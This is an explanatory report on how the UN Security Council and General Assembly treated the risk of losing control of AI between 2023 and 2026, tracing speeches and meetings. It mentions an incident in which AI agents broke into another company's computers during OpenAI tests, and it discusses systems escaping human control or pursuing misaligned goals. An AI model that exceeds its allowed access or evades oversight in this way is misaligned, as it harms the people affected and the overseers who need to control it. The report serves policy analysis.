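# How the UN Security Council and General Assembly have dealt with the risk of losing control of AI

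## What can the two UN bodies do about AI, and what do they mean by loss of control?

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. This definition comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announces the first brief by the panel's 40 experts, whom the UN General Assembly appointed to inform governments about AI. Governments have debated AI in both the UN Security Council and the General Assembly since July 2023. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University, reports that 128 of the 194 speeches at the Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four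 years earlier. Much of that discussion has little to do with loss of control, and the vocabulary speakers use makes it hard to tell which parts do.

### What the Council and the Assembly can do

The UN's founding treaty, the Charter, gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. The Council has 15 members. Five hold permanent seats (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. The Assembly has no comparable power over governments. If the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, it may order sanctions or the interruption of communications, and it may use force if those measures prove inadequate.

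A decision of that kind takes nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting, which need nine votes from any of the 15 members. So one permanent member cannot by itself stop the Council from discussing a subject.

The Charter mentions no particular technology. Lawyers and diplomats widely read it as technology-neutral, meaning that its rules depend on the effects of an act and not the means used, according to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. Nothing in the text excludes AI, but Council members have lacked agreement. By the study's count, the Council had adopted one text on technology as a subject in its own right up to March 2026, a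 presidential statement of October 2024. (A presidential statement is a text that all 15 members accept and the chair issues on their behalf.) In it the Council committed itself to considering scientific advances more systematically, but did not order any government to act.

Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, but on matters such as AI it can only make recommendations. Recommendations on peace and security need two thirds of the members present and voting; most other questions need a simple majority. Often no state asks for a vote, and the Assembly adopts the text by consensus. A government may dislike a text and still let it pass this way, so consensus does not prove that every state supports it, though a recorded vote would show who objected.

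The Charter also gives the Assembly a secondary role on security. It must refer any question that needs action to the Council, and while the Council is dealing with a particular dispute or situation, the Assembly may not make recommendations on it unless the Council asks. The Assembly does control the UN's budget and many of its bodies and forums, and on AI it has mostly set up new ones. In August 2025 it created two, neither of which can bind a state: the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others.

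### How AI gets onto the Council's programme

The Council has no standing agenda item on AI and receives no regular report on it. According to Security Council Report, whether the Council discusses AI depends on individual members, above all the one holding the presidency, which rotates monthly. The president shapes the month's programme and usually holds a "signature event" on a theme it chooses. Britain used its presidency this way to address AI in July 2023, as did the United States in December 2024, the Republic of Korea in September 2025 and France in September 2026.

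The Korean event suggests how much the choice matters. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the country's president, Lee Jae Myung, as chair, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yejin Choi of Stanford, as briefers. The convening state also circulates a concept note, which sets out the purpose of the meeting and the questions for speakers. The summary in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* opens with the spread of generative AI models, AI-enabled decision-support systems and AI-enabled weapon platforms, so a diplomat drafting a speech from that list would naturally write about war.

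The format of a Security Council meeting determines who may speak. A formal meeting has an agenda item and, when held in public, a published verbatim record. The Council has held meetings on AI under a very broad item, "Maintenance of international peace and security". The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the Council's guide to its own working methods, distinguishes several kinds of public meeting. In a briefing, invited speakers address the Council and its members may respond. In an open debate, any other UN member may also ask for the floor. The guide encourages all speakers to stay within five minutes, but there were so many at the first open debate on AI, in September 2025, that it ran to two resumed sittings. An open debate is far more useful than a briefing for learning what the wider membership thinks.

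An Arria-formula meeting is an informal gathering that Council members call, and it does not count as a meeting of the Council. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meetings* (2020) traces the name to March 1992, when a Croatian priest wanted to give Council members an eyewitness account of the violence in Bosnia. Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador and that month's Council president, could find no formal way to hear him, so he invited his colleagues to meet the priest in the delegates' lounge. Such meetings still don't need the agreement of the whole Council, and they usually leave no official record or outcome, which makes them useful for awkward subjects. In March 2018, for example, the Council rejected a formal briefing on human rights in Syria in a procedural vote, and members immediately held an Arria-formula meeting.

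Nearly two thirds of the 23 meetings that the Council and its members held on technology between 2016 and 2025 were informal Arria-formula meetings, which Security Council Report attributes partly to political sensitivity. A slightly larger share of the meetings on AI were formal, with three formal meetings and two informal ones by the end of 2025.

### Three things called "human control"

Human control of AI is easy to endorse, partly because the phrase covers three different subjects.

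One is control over the use of force. On 24 November 2026 Guterres told the Council that AI must not erode "human control over the use of force and the decision to kill", according to *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. He was talking mainly about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) quotes a blunter line from the same speech, "killer robots must have no place in our future". The objection applies even if such a weapon works perfectly, because people have handed it a decision they should have kept.

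Loss of control can also mean losing human control over nuclear launch. In the same speech, Guterres warned against building AI into the systems that command nuclear forces. According to Xinhua, he said that only people should ever decide whether to use these weapons. Here too, the remedy is for states not to delegate the decision to AI.

Loss of control can also mean losing control of an AI system that pursues goals of its own, which can happen without a weapon being involved or anyone deciding to give up control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addressed this risk when it examined an incident in summer 2026, in which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) broke into another company's computers during tests at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Panel warned that halting the incident is "no assurance that humans will keep control of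 more capable systems". Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, gives three conditions for loss of control: the system has a misaligned goal, meaning one that its makers or users did not intend; it is capable of pursuing that goal; and its environment lets it.

That last point is why the distinction matters for policy. A government can promise to keep a person in charge of its missiles, and then keep the promise. It cannot promise in the same way that an AI system will stay within its instructions, because that depends on whether anyone knows how to build one that does. A ban on delegation is no help to an operator who wants control and hasn't got it. (The problems can overlap, of course. A misaligned system inside a weapon would raise both.)

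Guterres's November speech called for human control but did not list an AI system escaping its operators among the dangers. In Xinhua's account, he named three risks to peace and security: AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods, and an "uncontrolled race", meaning the competition between companies and between states. He also asked for common baselines for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and for shared methods to evaluate and verify risks. Both would bear on loss of control. He had recognised that danger two months earlier, when, as the Center on International Cooperation notes, he named runaway AI as one of three "existential threats", but the November debate was about conflict resolution and he spoke about conflict.

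"Meaningful human control" is a stock phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used it about advanced AI itself when he addressed the Council in September 2026. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he called for keeping advanced AI under such control and said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. At the same meeting, Russia's deputy representative wanted human control over the functions of AI, with each state deciding on the controls at national level, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language dispatch. That could refer to weapons, chatbots or anything in between, so it is weak evidence of a position on loss of control.

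Like "control", the word "existential" does not make clear which risk a speaker means. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, an official summary of the September 2025 debate, attributes the possible existential threat to AI's "misuse or weaponization". Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, and in that case the system may be obeying its user exactly. It is therefore useful to ask of any of these speeches exactly what humans are supposed to keep control of.

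### Military and non-military AI

The UN deals with military and non-military AI separately. A group of government experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly added a resolution on AI in the military domain. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the resolution affirmed that international law applies to military uses of AI and asked the Secretary-General for a report with particular attention to areas other than autonomous weapons. The Scientific Panel's mandate covers AI "in the non-military domain", and its reports feed into the Global Dialogue.

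The Security Council and the General Assembly held meetings on AI a day apart in September 2025, but their discussions barely overlapped. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, describes a Council debate in which many speakers wanted formal measures to control military uses of AI, and an Assembly meeting the next day to launch the Global Dialogue, which left out military uses and addressed AI's social, economic and scientific effects.

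Loss of control fits poorly into this arrangement. The systems that raise the concern come mostly from companies, so they fall on the civilian track, but the Panel's mandate excludes similar systems used by armed forces. The Security Council, the one body with binding powers, deals with peace and security, so a state that wants it to look at frontier AI must first argue that commercial software is a security matter. France did this in September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends) easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. That argument was about misuse, but it led to what the Center calls the Council's first meeting focused specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including potential loss of human control.

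According to Security Council Report, some Council members would rather leave such matters to the Assembly and specialised forums, and Russia in particular has worried about the Council pre-empting their results. This caution leaves the work fragmented, with each UN body examining its own technology or sector. Security Council Report judges that Council members have no shared analysis of what new technologies mean for peace and security. Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses is "blurring".

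### Main events, July 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Body | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Security Council | Britain convenes the first formal meeting on AI, a briefing |
| October 2023 | Secretary-General | Guterres sets up a High-level Advisory Body on AI |
| December 2023 | Council members | Albania and the United Arab Emirates hold an Arria-formula meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation |
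| 21 March 2024 | General Assembly | Adopts its first resolution on AI in general, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems |
| 1 July 2024 | General Assembly | Adopts a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity |
| September 2024 | Advisory Body | Publishes its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* |
| 22 September 2024 | UN member states | Adopt the Global Digital Compact, which provides for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
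| 21 October 2024 | Security Council | Adopts a presidential statement on scientific developments and peace |
| 19 December 2024 | Security Council | The United States convenes the second formal meeting on AI |
| 24 December 2024 | General Assembly | Adopts a resolution on AI in the military domain |
| 4 April 2025 | Council members | Greece, France and the Republic of Korea hold an Arria-formula meeting on trustworthy AI |
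| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly | Creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue (resolution 79/325) |
| 24 September 2025 | Security Council | The Republic of Korea convenes the first open debate on AI |
| 25 September 2025 | General Assembly | Launches the Global Dialogue, with sessions to follow in 2026 and 2027 |
| February 2026 | General Assembly | Appoints the Scientific Panel's 40 members |
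| 21 September 2026 | Scientific Panel | Releases its first thematic brief, on AI agents and loss of control |
| 23 September 2026 | Security Council | France convenes a briefing on frontier AI, with Bengio and company heads |
| 24 November 2026 | Security Council | Holds an open debate on conflict resolution and rapid technological change |

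## What was said about loss of control at the first Security Council debate in July 2023?

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. The UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) records speeches by António Guterres, two outside experts and all 15 members. One of the experts said that AI could cause human extinction. Most of the governments that spoke after him talked about disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons.

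### Why Britain called the meeting, and what it asked

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a short statement urging the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority. More than 370 experts and industry figures signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). On 7 June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. Britain presided over the Council in July, and Security Council Report saw the meeting on AI as part of the same campaign. The UK government's press release of 18 July, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation to manage the global implications*, also linked the meeting to the summit.

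Britain seems to have wanted less from the Council than from the summit. Barbara Woodward, its UN ambassador, said the summit would allow "a truly global multilateral discussion", according to Newsday's *UN council to hold first meeting on potential threats of artificial intelligence* (2023). At the Council, members would hear from experts and begin a discussion. Her deputy, James Kariuki, spoke of "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks" in an interview for PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023). Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) states, "No outcome is anticipated". It also names two experts who did not end up briefing the Council, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the investor Kai-Fu Lee.

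When reporters asked Woodward about the dangers, she gave two examples, unregulated autonomous weapons and AI in control of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*. Neither example involves an AI system escaping its operators' control.

In the concept note, *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, Woodward (2023) went a little further, telling members that many leading experts had warned that more general AI technologies, "as yet undeveloped", could endanger humanity. But the next sentence, on "AI frontier risks", lists biosecurity, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction, which mostly concern what people might do with AI. The note does not mention a system that its operators cannot stop. The closest it comes is a passage on security flaws that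 malicious outsiders might use to hijack a system.

Britain then put three questions to the members:

- How could they promote safe and responsible development of AI while seizing the opportunities it brings for sustainable development?
- How could AI improve the UN's own peace and security work, and what precautions might peacekeepers need?
- How could the Council better monitor and prevent the risk of AI making conflicts and instability worse?

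A delegation could fully answer all three questions without mentioning loss of control, so a government's silence on the subject that morning is weak evidence that it had considered the risk and dismissed it.

### Jack Clark on misuse, unpredictability and company power

Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after working at OpenAI. He and the second expert spoke by video, according to ClickOrlando's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023).

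Clark said that ten years earlier the company DeepMind had taught a system to play Space Invaders and Pong, and that the same techniques now produced systems that beat military pilots in simulated air combat and stabilised the plasma in fusion reactors. Only private companies had the computers, data and money for this work, he said, so they would probably go on deciding how the technology developed. He thought governments should not leave these decisions to them, because AI has two dangerous properties.

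One problem is the potential for misuse. A system that helps people understand biology may also help them build a biological weapon. The other is unpredictability. Clark compared AI developers to people building engines without understanding combustion. Once a system is in use, people find uses for it that its developers never expected, and it may show "subtle problems" that nobody noticed during development.

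Clark could easily have raised loss of control at this point, but he did not describe a system that has aims of its own or resists being switched off. *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023), the text he posted afterwards, refers to "problems or tendencies", which is perhaps a step closer, but he said the text differed from the speech by about 20 words, with no real changes of substance.

Clark's proposed remedy was to test AI systems. In 2023 there were no standards, or even agreed good practice, for testing the most advanced models for discrimination, misuse or safety, so governments knew less about them than the companies they wanted to regulate. Clark predicted that any regulation without good measurement would fail. He pointed out that people in critical jobs, from the emergency services to the military, have to pass rigorous tests, and asked why AI should be different.

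If, as Clark's briefing suggests, a system can show problems in use that nobody found in development, tests before release may miss them too. The tests are still worth doing, since a government is better off with poor measurements than with none, but a clean result would not establish that people can control the system.

Clark also treated concentrated power as a concern in its own right. He asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of labour that a few companies can sell at the speed of a computer, which gives them great political influence. Introducing his published text, he argued that solving safety might not mean much if control of AI stayed so concentrated that society became unstable, and he admitted that some people would find this controversial. Alongside his speech, ClickOrlando reported the objection that strict rules may suit the richest companies, since smaller rivals cannot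 afford to comply. Clark also warned of regulatory capture, where an industry bends the rules to its advantage, but he saw it as the result of governments failing to invest in testing. He was himself an executive of one of the companies that governments would be regulating.

### Zeng Yi on extinction and life-and-death decisions

The second expert, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had signed the extinction statement in May. He spoke more directly about catastrophe than anyone else at the meeting, although he had a low opinion of the AI that existed then.

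Zeng said that present AI systems are information-processing tools that seem intelligent but have no real understanding. He argued that they therefore cannot be trusted as responsible agents and should not make life-and-death decisions for humans. He said governments should keep human control of every AI-enabled weapon and leave the final decision on nuclear weapons to people. He also opposed using AI to automate diplomacy, because it might exploit human weaknesses such as deception and distrust. He objected to chatbots writing "I think", because there is no "I" in the model.

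He went beyond the familiar demand for human control by specifying that the control has to be "adequate, effective and responsible". An operator whom the machine has overloaded with information does not have that kind of control, even if the operator must approve every strike.

Zeng then told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. In the near term, he said, people have no protection against an AI system that exploits human weaknesses, and such a system would not know what humans, life or death are. His long-term concern was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said that nobody has given such a system "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and that finding a solution could take decades. His written version, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (Zeng, 2023), refers to AI "replacing" humankind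 as well as causing its extinction.

The long-term argument is the stronger of the two. It is the clearest description of misalignment that anyone gave that morning: a very capable system does harm because its makers never gave it a reason to care about people. In the near-term argument, Zeng did not explain how a tool without understanding would go from manipulating people to killing all of them. It's hard to supply the missing steps without assuming either a much more capable system or a human who uses the tool as a weapon.

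Zeng proposed that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security, to deal with both near-term and long-term problems. He said experts would find it easier than diplomats to reach a consensus on scientific questions. None of the 15 members responded to the idea. Switzerland's ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, quoted Zeng on a different point, that AI should "never, ever pretend to be human".

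### Mozambique's treaty and its condition

Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, went further than any other elected member in warning about loss of control. He said that fears that the technology "may no longer be safely controllable" were warranted, and that certain models had already shown capabilities beyond the understanding and control of their creators. He recalled the tale of the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a trainee magician enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot make it stop, and floods the house. The tale illustrates how loss of control can cause harm without any malice. Gonçalves was less accurate when he called AI models self-programming machines in a continuous loop of self-improvement, since the chatbots of 2023 were trained and updated by their developers.

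Gonçalves then made three proposals, the first of which was a treaty. According to the verbatim record, he said that "in the event that credible evidence emerges" that AI poses an existential risk, it would be crucial to negotiate an intergovernmental treaty to govern and monitor its use. In the UN press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, he instead notes the "credible evidence" that AI poses a real risk and concludes that an agreement is therefore crucial. The summary is marked as not an official record, and the verbatim text is the better authority. Gonçalves spoke in English, so translation cannot account for the difference.

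Mozambique asked governments to start negotiating if evidence appeared, rather than immediately, but Gonçalves did not say what would count as evidence or who would judge it. The condition also fits awkwardly with the rest of his speech, because if some models really had surpassed their creators' control, it is unclear what further evidence he was waiting for.

The press summary is unreliable on this subject in other ways too. It omits Guterres's reference to "catastrophic and existential risks" and the only passage in which a government mentioned alignment.

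### Ecuador, Albania and Japan

That government was Ecuador, whose ambassador, Hernán Pérez Loose, told the Council at the end of his speech that AI researchers speak of "the problem of alignment". He explained it as how to ensure that AI's discoveries serve people and do not destroy them, and said that Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had faced the same question. Researchers mean something slightly different, since alignment is about the AI system's own goals. The physicists worried about what governments would do with the bomb, which had no goals, so the only state to use the word gave it a sense much closer to misuse. Pérez Loose also spoke of an "existential challenge", but there he meant the use of robots in war. His remedy was a legally binding international framework for AI, which was broader than Mozambique's and had no condition attached.

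Albania's ambassador, Ferit Hoxha, said that some people, "more alarmist", had warned of risks to civilisation. He accepted one of the main reasons for their alarm, that even the engineers who design AI models often do not fully understand how the models arrive at their outputs, and he thought this rightly raised serious questions. The particular dangers he talked about were deepfakes, election interference, cyberweapons and biological weapons.

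Japan's minister, Takei Shunsuke, asked whether humanity had "the self-discipline to control" AI, and answered that people can and should control it, "not the other way around". Self-discipline helps a government that already has the means of control but is tempted not to use them. It would do little about the problem Clark had just described to the Council, which was that developers do not understand their own systems.

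### The other elected members, Britain and France

Britain, France and the remaining six elected members did not discuss losing control of an AI system that acts on its own, though a few used similar language. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, who chaired the meeting, spoke of minimising "the risks to humanity" without saying which risks, and wanted AI to be "safe and predictable by design". Ghana's warning against "non-human control" and Brazil's reference to "meaningful human control" were both about weapons.

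| Member | Main dangers it named | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Disinformation, help in acquiring weapons of mass destruction, disruption of strategic stability | Global governance of AI, and its own summit on AI safety |
| France | Information warfare "above all", cyberattacks, changes in the nature of conflict | A framework for lethal autonomous weapons, and standards agreed through the UN |
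| Switzerland | Disinformation, cyberoperations, biased data | A common framework for governments, companies and researchers |
| United Arab Emirates | Hatred and disinformation, attacks on infrastructure, bias | Agreed rules "before it is too late", without overregulation |
| Malta | Cyberattacks, disinformation, autonomous weapons, discriminatory algorithms | A ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and common global standards |
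| Gabon | Terrorists and criminals using AI, cyberattacks, disinformation | A regulatory framework, and local ownership of the technology |
| Ghana | Autonomous weapons and the arms races they provoke, fabricated content | Principles drawn up by the whole UN membership |
| Brazil | Autonomous weapons, AI combined with weapons of mass destruction, bias | The General Assembly as the main forum |

No member in the table spoke mainly about economic development. Gabon spoke mostly about AI's benefits, but largely those for peacekeeping and rebuilding after wars. The United Arab Emirates argued that emerging countries need flexible rules so that their research can support growth. Mozambique, which is not in the table, worried both about uncontrollable AI and about being left without AI. It pointed out that data, computing power, electricity and skills are very unevenly spread around the world,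 and wanted a pact for sharing technological knowledge.

Brazil made the most considered case against treating AI as a Council matter. Its ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, argued that companies had developed AI mostly for civilian purposes and that its largest effects would come from peaceful uses, so it was premature to see it mainly as a question of peace and security. He said the General Assembly was "best suited" to a long-term discussion. His argument is persuasive for most of the issues speakers raised that day, such as bias and unequal access, but less so for loss of control, because a civilian system that nobody could stop might threaten security whatever its makers had built it for. Danese partly allowed for this by saying that the Council should stay ready to respond to any incident involving AI.

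Ghana agreed that principles for AI should not be left to the Council alone. Switzerland and Malta saw a larger role for the Council. Switzerland's Baeriswyl said it had a responsibility to monitor AI proactively, and Malta's ambassador, Vanessa Frazier, spoke of an "anticipatory role", but neither said what it should look for.

China did not want AI to become a "runaway horse", the United States warned against using it to repress people, and Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss it, according to Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023).

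In *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, a commentary for the Millennium Project, Glenn (2023) complained that no speaker had distinguished AI built for narrow tasks from general AI and superintelligence, though he credited Zeng with mentioning superintelligence. The criticism is fair, because rules that would deal with deepfakes may do nothing about a superintelligence, and a speaker who calls both "AI" can ask for "guardrails" without saying which one they are for. Glenn also thought that every member except Russia seemed to endorse a UN framework for governing AI, but Cleverly had not asked for one. He had mentioned UN agencies alongside the Group of Seven, the Group of 20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

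### What the meeting produced

The Council had made no decision when Woodward, who had taken over the chair, closed the meeting at 12.15 p.m. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which catalogues UN activity on AI, marks the meeting "No voting". The Council issued no presidential statement either; the list in Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) has none from 2023. It did not set up Zeng's working group, ask for a report or arrange to discuss the subject again.

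Speakers referred to two initiatives that later went ahead, but neither resulted from the meeting. Guterres had already announced his plan for an advisory board on AI, and Sunak had already announced his summit, which took place outside the UN in November and led to a declaration on AI safety.

The meeting set a precedent. The Council adopted the agenda without a vote, although Brazil and Russia went on to express doubts, and this made it harder to argue later that AI had no place on the Council's programme. Albania and the United Arab Emirates were the first members to build on the precedent, and they chose hate speech and disinformation as the subject of their informal meeting that December.

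## How did the Council treat loss of control at its meetings of 2024 and 2025?

The Council held two more formal meetings on AI between July 2023 and the end of 2025. At the first, a leading computer scientist told members that machines smarter than people would stay under human control. Another leading computer scientist said at the second meeting, nine months later, that nobody knew how to ensure this. Few governments addressed either claim.

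### The informal meetings

According to Security Council Report, Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an Arria-formula meeting on hate speech and disinformation on 19 December 2023. Both topics are mostly problems of misuse.

Greece, France and the Republic of Korea held the next informal meeting on AI, about its trustworthiness, on 4 April 2025. According to a United Nations transcript, the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, later told the Council that its open debate that September built on the April meeting. He then talked about disinformation, cyberattacks, the danger of escalation and the need to invest in defensive uses of AI. This is only indirect evidence of what people discussed in April, but it doesn't suggest that loss of control was a priority for the organisers.

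### What the United States asked in December 2024

The United States called the Council's second formal meeting on AI, a briefing on 19 December 2024 with Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, in the chair. As Security Council Report summarises the concept note, it put these questions to members:

- How can governments ensure that people develop and use AI responsibly?
- How can they govern AI in a way that supports peace and security and narrows digital divides?
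- What more can they do to identify and reduce AI's risks, while avoiding a patchwork of rules that would hamper innovation and keep AI's benefits from developing countries?
- What more can they do to put safeguards on military AI?

Loss of control would fit under the general question about risks, but the United States tied that question to a warning against the wrong sort of regulation. It also invited two generally optimistic briefers: Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer science professor at Stanford University.

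### LeCun's assurance

At the Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), LeCun said there was no evidence that the AI of the day posed any existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. His reason was that the systems still dealt mainly in text, did not understand the physical world, had no lasting memory and could not really reason or plan.

He expected all of that to change, probably over the next decade or two. AI would match and then surpass human intelligence, and be able to remember, reason and plan. He said these superintelligent systems would still "do our bidding and remain under our control", with guardrails shaping their behaviour much as inviolable laws would shape human behaviour.

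LeCun's claim that present systems are safe because they cannot plan gives no reason to trust later systems that can. The safety of those systems would depend on guardrails, and he did not explain how anyone would build them or check that they worked. He compared them to laws that nobody can break, but people break real laws, and whether engineers can build unbreakable ones into a machine is the point in dispute. His description of the technology is also out of date. The AI agents that broke into another company's computers in the summer of 2026 were carrying out tasks with many steps.

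LeCun gave more of his speech to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download, run and adapt. He argued that people will soon get most of their information through AI, and that many governments will not accept a handful of companies controlling it. He therefore wanted data centres around the world to share the work of training free models on material from every culture. He also asked governments to harmonise their rules so that they did not hinder open-source models. Meta had an interest in this, as LeCun more or less acknowledged by describing the success of its Llama models. People had downloaded them 650 million times since mid-2023 and made 85,000 derived models from them.

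LeCun said that open-source software has historically been more secure than proprietary software. This makes sense for ordinary programs, because many people can read and repair the code. It is less clear that the advantage carries over to AI models, whose behaviour even their developers cannot fully explain, as Jack Clark had told the Council in 2023. Anyone who adapts a downloaded model can also weaken its guardrails, and a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw cannot recall the copies. LeCun said that models must go through rigorous testing, but he did not discuss what happens when the testing misses a flaw.

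### Li's case for public investment

Li did not mention loss of control. The risks she listed were biased algorithms, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems, and she said that researchers still understood little about the scale of these risks. Her main worry was that a few large companies and countries had most of the computing power and data. She asked governments to invest in AI as well as regulate it, by paying for basic research, education and shared computers.

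She also proposed an international AI research institute, a network of centres that would pool countries' resources and set norms for responsible development. Such an institute might well study how to keep advanced systems under control, though Li did not suggest this. Her general argument that policy should follow evidence is hard to dispute, but it works better for some risks than others. Governments can measure disinformation as it spreads and adjust their response. If a loss of control could not be reversed, they would need to act before they had the best evidence.

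### The members in December 2024

Of the 12 members other than the United States, China and Russia, only the Republic of Korea clearly named the risk. Its ambassador, Hwang Joon-kook, said that future threats could come from humans abusing AI but also "from AI being out of human control". He called AI potentially unpredictable, with unlimited knowledge and unbounded influence, and said the best hope was cooperation across borders. This short passage came at the end of his speech, after his three recommendations, which concerned ethics, principles for military AI and information sharing.

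Mozambique and Ecuador, which had come closest to discussing loss of control in 2023, dropped the subject. Mozambique now proposed binding standards on AI in armed conflict, and its foreign minister did not mention a treaty on existential risk. Ecuador's foreign minister warned of the "uncontrolled development" of AI, but she meant development without regulation. Slovenia repeated António Guterres's description of AI as an existential threat, but its examples were cyber operations, disinformation, terrorist propaganda and autonomous weapons. Britain, which had first brought AI to the Council, acknowledged that AI could escalate conflicts but spent most of its speech on the opportunities.

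No participant challenged LeCun, and several Council members thanked him for an insightful briefing. The meeting lasted just over two hours, and the Council made no decision.

### The open debate of September 2025

The Republic of Korea held the presidency in September 2025 and could now frame the discussion itself. According to Security Council Report, it used its concept note to ask how states could use and guide AI to advance peace, and how the Council could help ensure that AI is used responsibly in work such as peace operations and early warning and strengthen international efforts already under way. It also asked members to name "the most immediate risks posed by the misuse of AI". Like Britain's questions in 2023, this one gave delegations no particular reason to mention loss of control, which is not a form of misuse and which most governments do not see as an immediate risk.

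The debate began on 24 September and resumed on each of the next two days. Representatives of 76 UN member states, the Holy See, the European Council, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Interpol spoke. The UN's online transcripts are produced by speech-recognition software, and the UN warns that they are not official records. They contain obvious mistakes. For example, a speaker labelled as Lithuania's presented a report by Liechtenstein, and Lithuania's actual representative spoke the following day. Many speeches also went through an interpreter. The transcripts are therefore a fair guide to the subjects a government raised, but a weaker guide to its exact words.

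### Bengio's three risks

Yoshua Bengio spoke by video. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, and runs LawZero, a non-profit he founded to work on safer AI. He said that if recent trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. Companies had started using AI for AI research, which might speed this up. But he said scientists still did not know how to design a system that would never harm people and would always follow instructions.

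He took three risks from the report, in this order in the United Nations transcript:

- Concentration of power. A few companies, countries or individuals might use very capable AI to gain an overwhelming economic, political or military advantage.
- Malicious use. AI could make it easier to develop chemical and biological weapons, attack computer networks and run persuasive disinformation campaigns.
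- Misalignment and, at its extreme, loss of human control. If systems went beyond human abilities and nobody could guarantee that they shared human intentions, AI might come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", which would put all of humanity at risk.

The UN press summary of that day, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, mentions loss of control in his list but omits his stronger passage about humanity as a whole.

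Bengio made this outcome conditional on further progress and a failure to solve the safety problem, rather than predicting it. He argued that governments should plan for such outcomes "even if their probability is small". As with insurance, a small chance of a vast and permanent loss can justify spending money now. But he gave no estimate of the chance, and a foreign minister who also has wars and cyberattacks to deal with needs some idea of its size. His present-day examples were also weaker than the argument. He mentioned chatbots that had contributed to endangering people in a mental health crisis, which shows a system behaving in ways its makers did not want, but he also mentioned deepfakes, where the system usually does what the user asks.

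Bengio proposed much more research into safe AI, including his own attempt to build a system that would check whether other AI systems were following their instructions. Such a system would be one of the guardrails that LeCun had assumed would exist. Researchers would still need a way to know whether the checker was reliable.

He said governments needed to see much more of the companies' work and have more control over it. He supported international "red lines", limits that no developer may cross, which he and about 200 other public figures and experts had called for that week. Because countries may not trust one another, they would need technical ways to verify that others were keeping an agreement, as they have for nuclear weapons. Researchers were working on both software and hardware methods. This was the most useful part of the briefing for the Council, because a ban on dangerous AI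 development would achieve little if governments could not tell whether their rivals were obeying it.

### Choi's case for smaller systems

Yejin Choi, the other outside briefer, spoke about who gets to build AI and did not discuss loss of control. She said developers had made progress mainly by using ever more data and computing power. Few institutions could afford this, so a handful of companies in a few countries built the most advanced models. She thought science suffered because researchers elsewhere could not try out other approaches.

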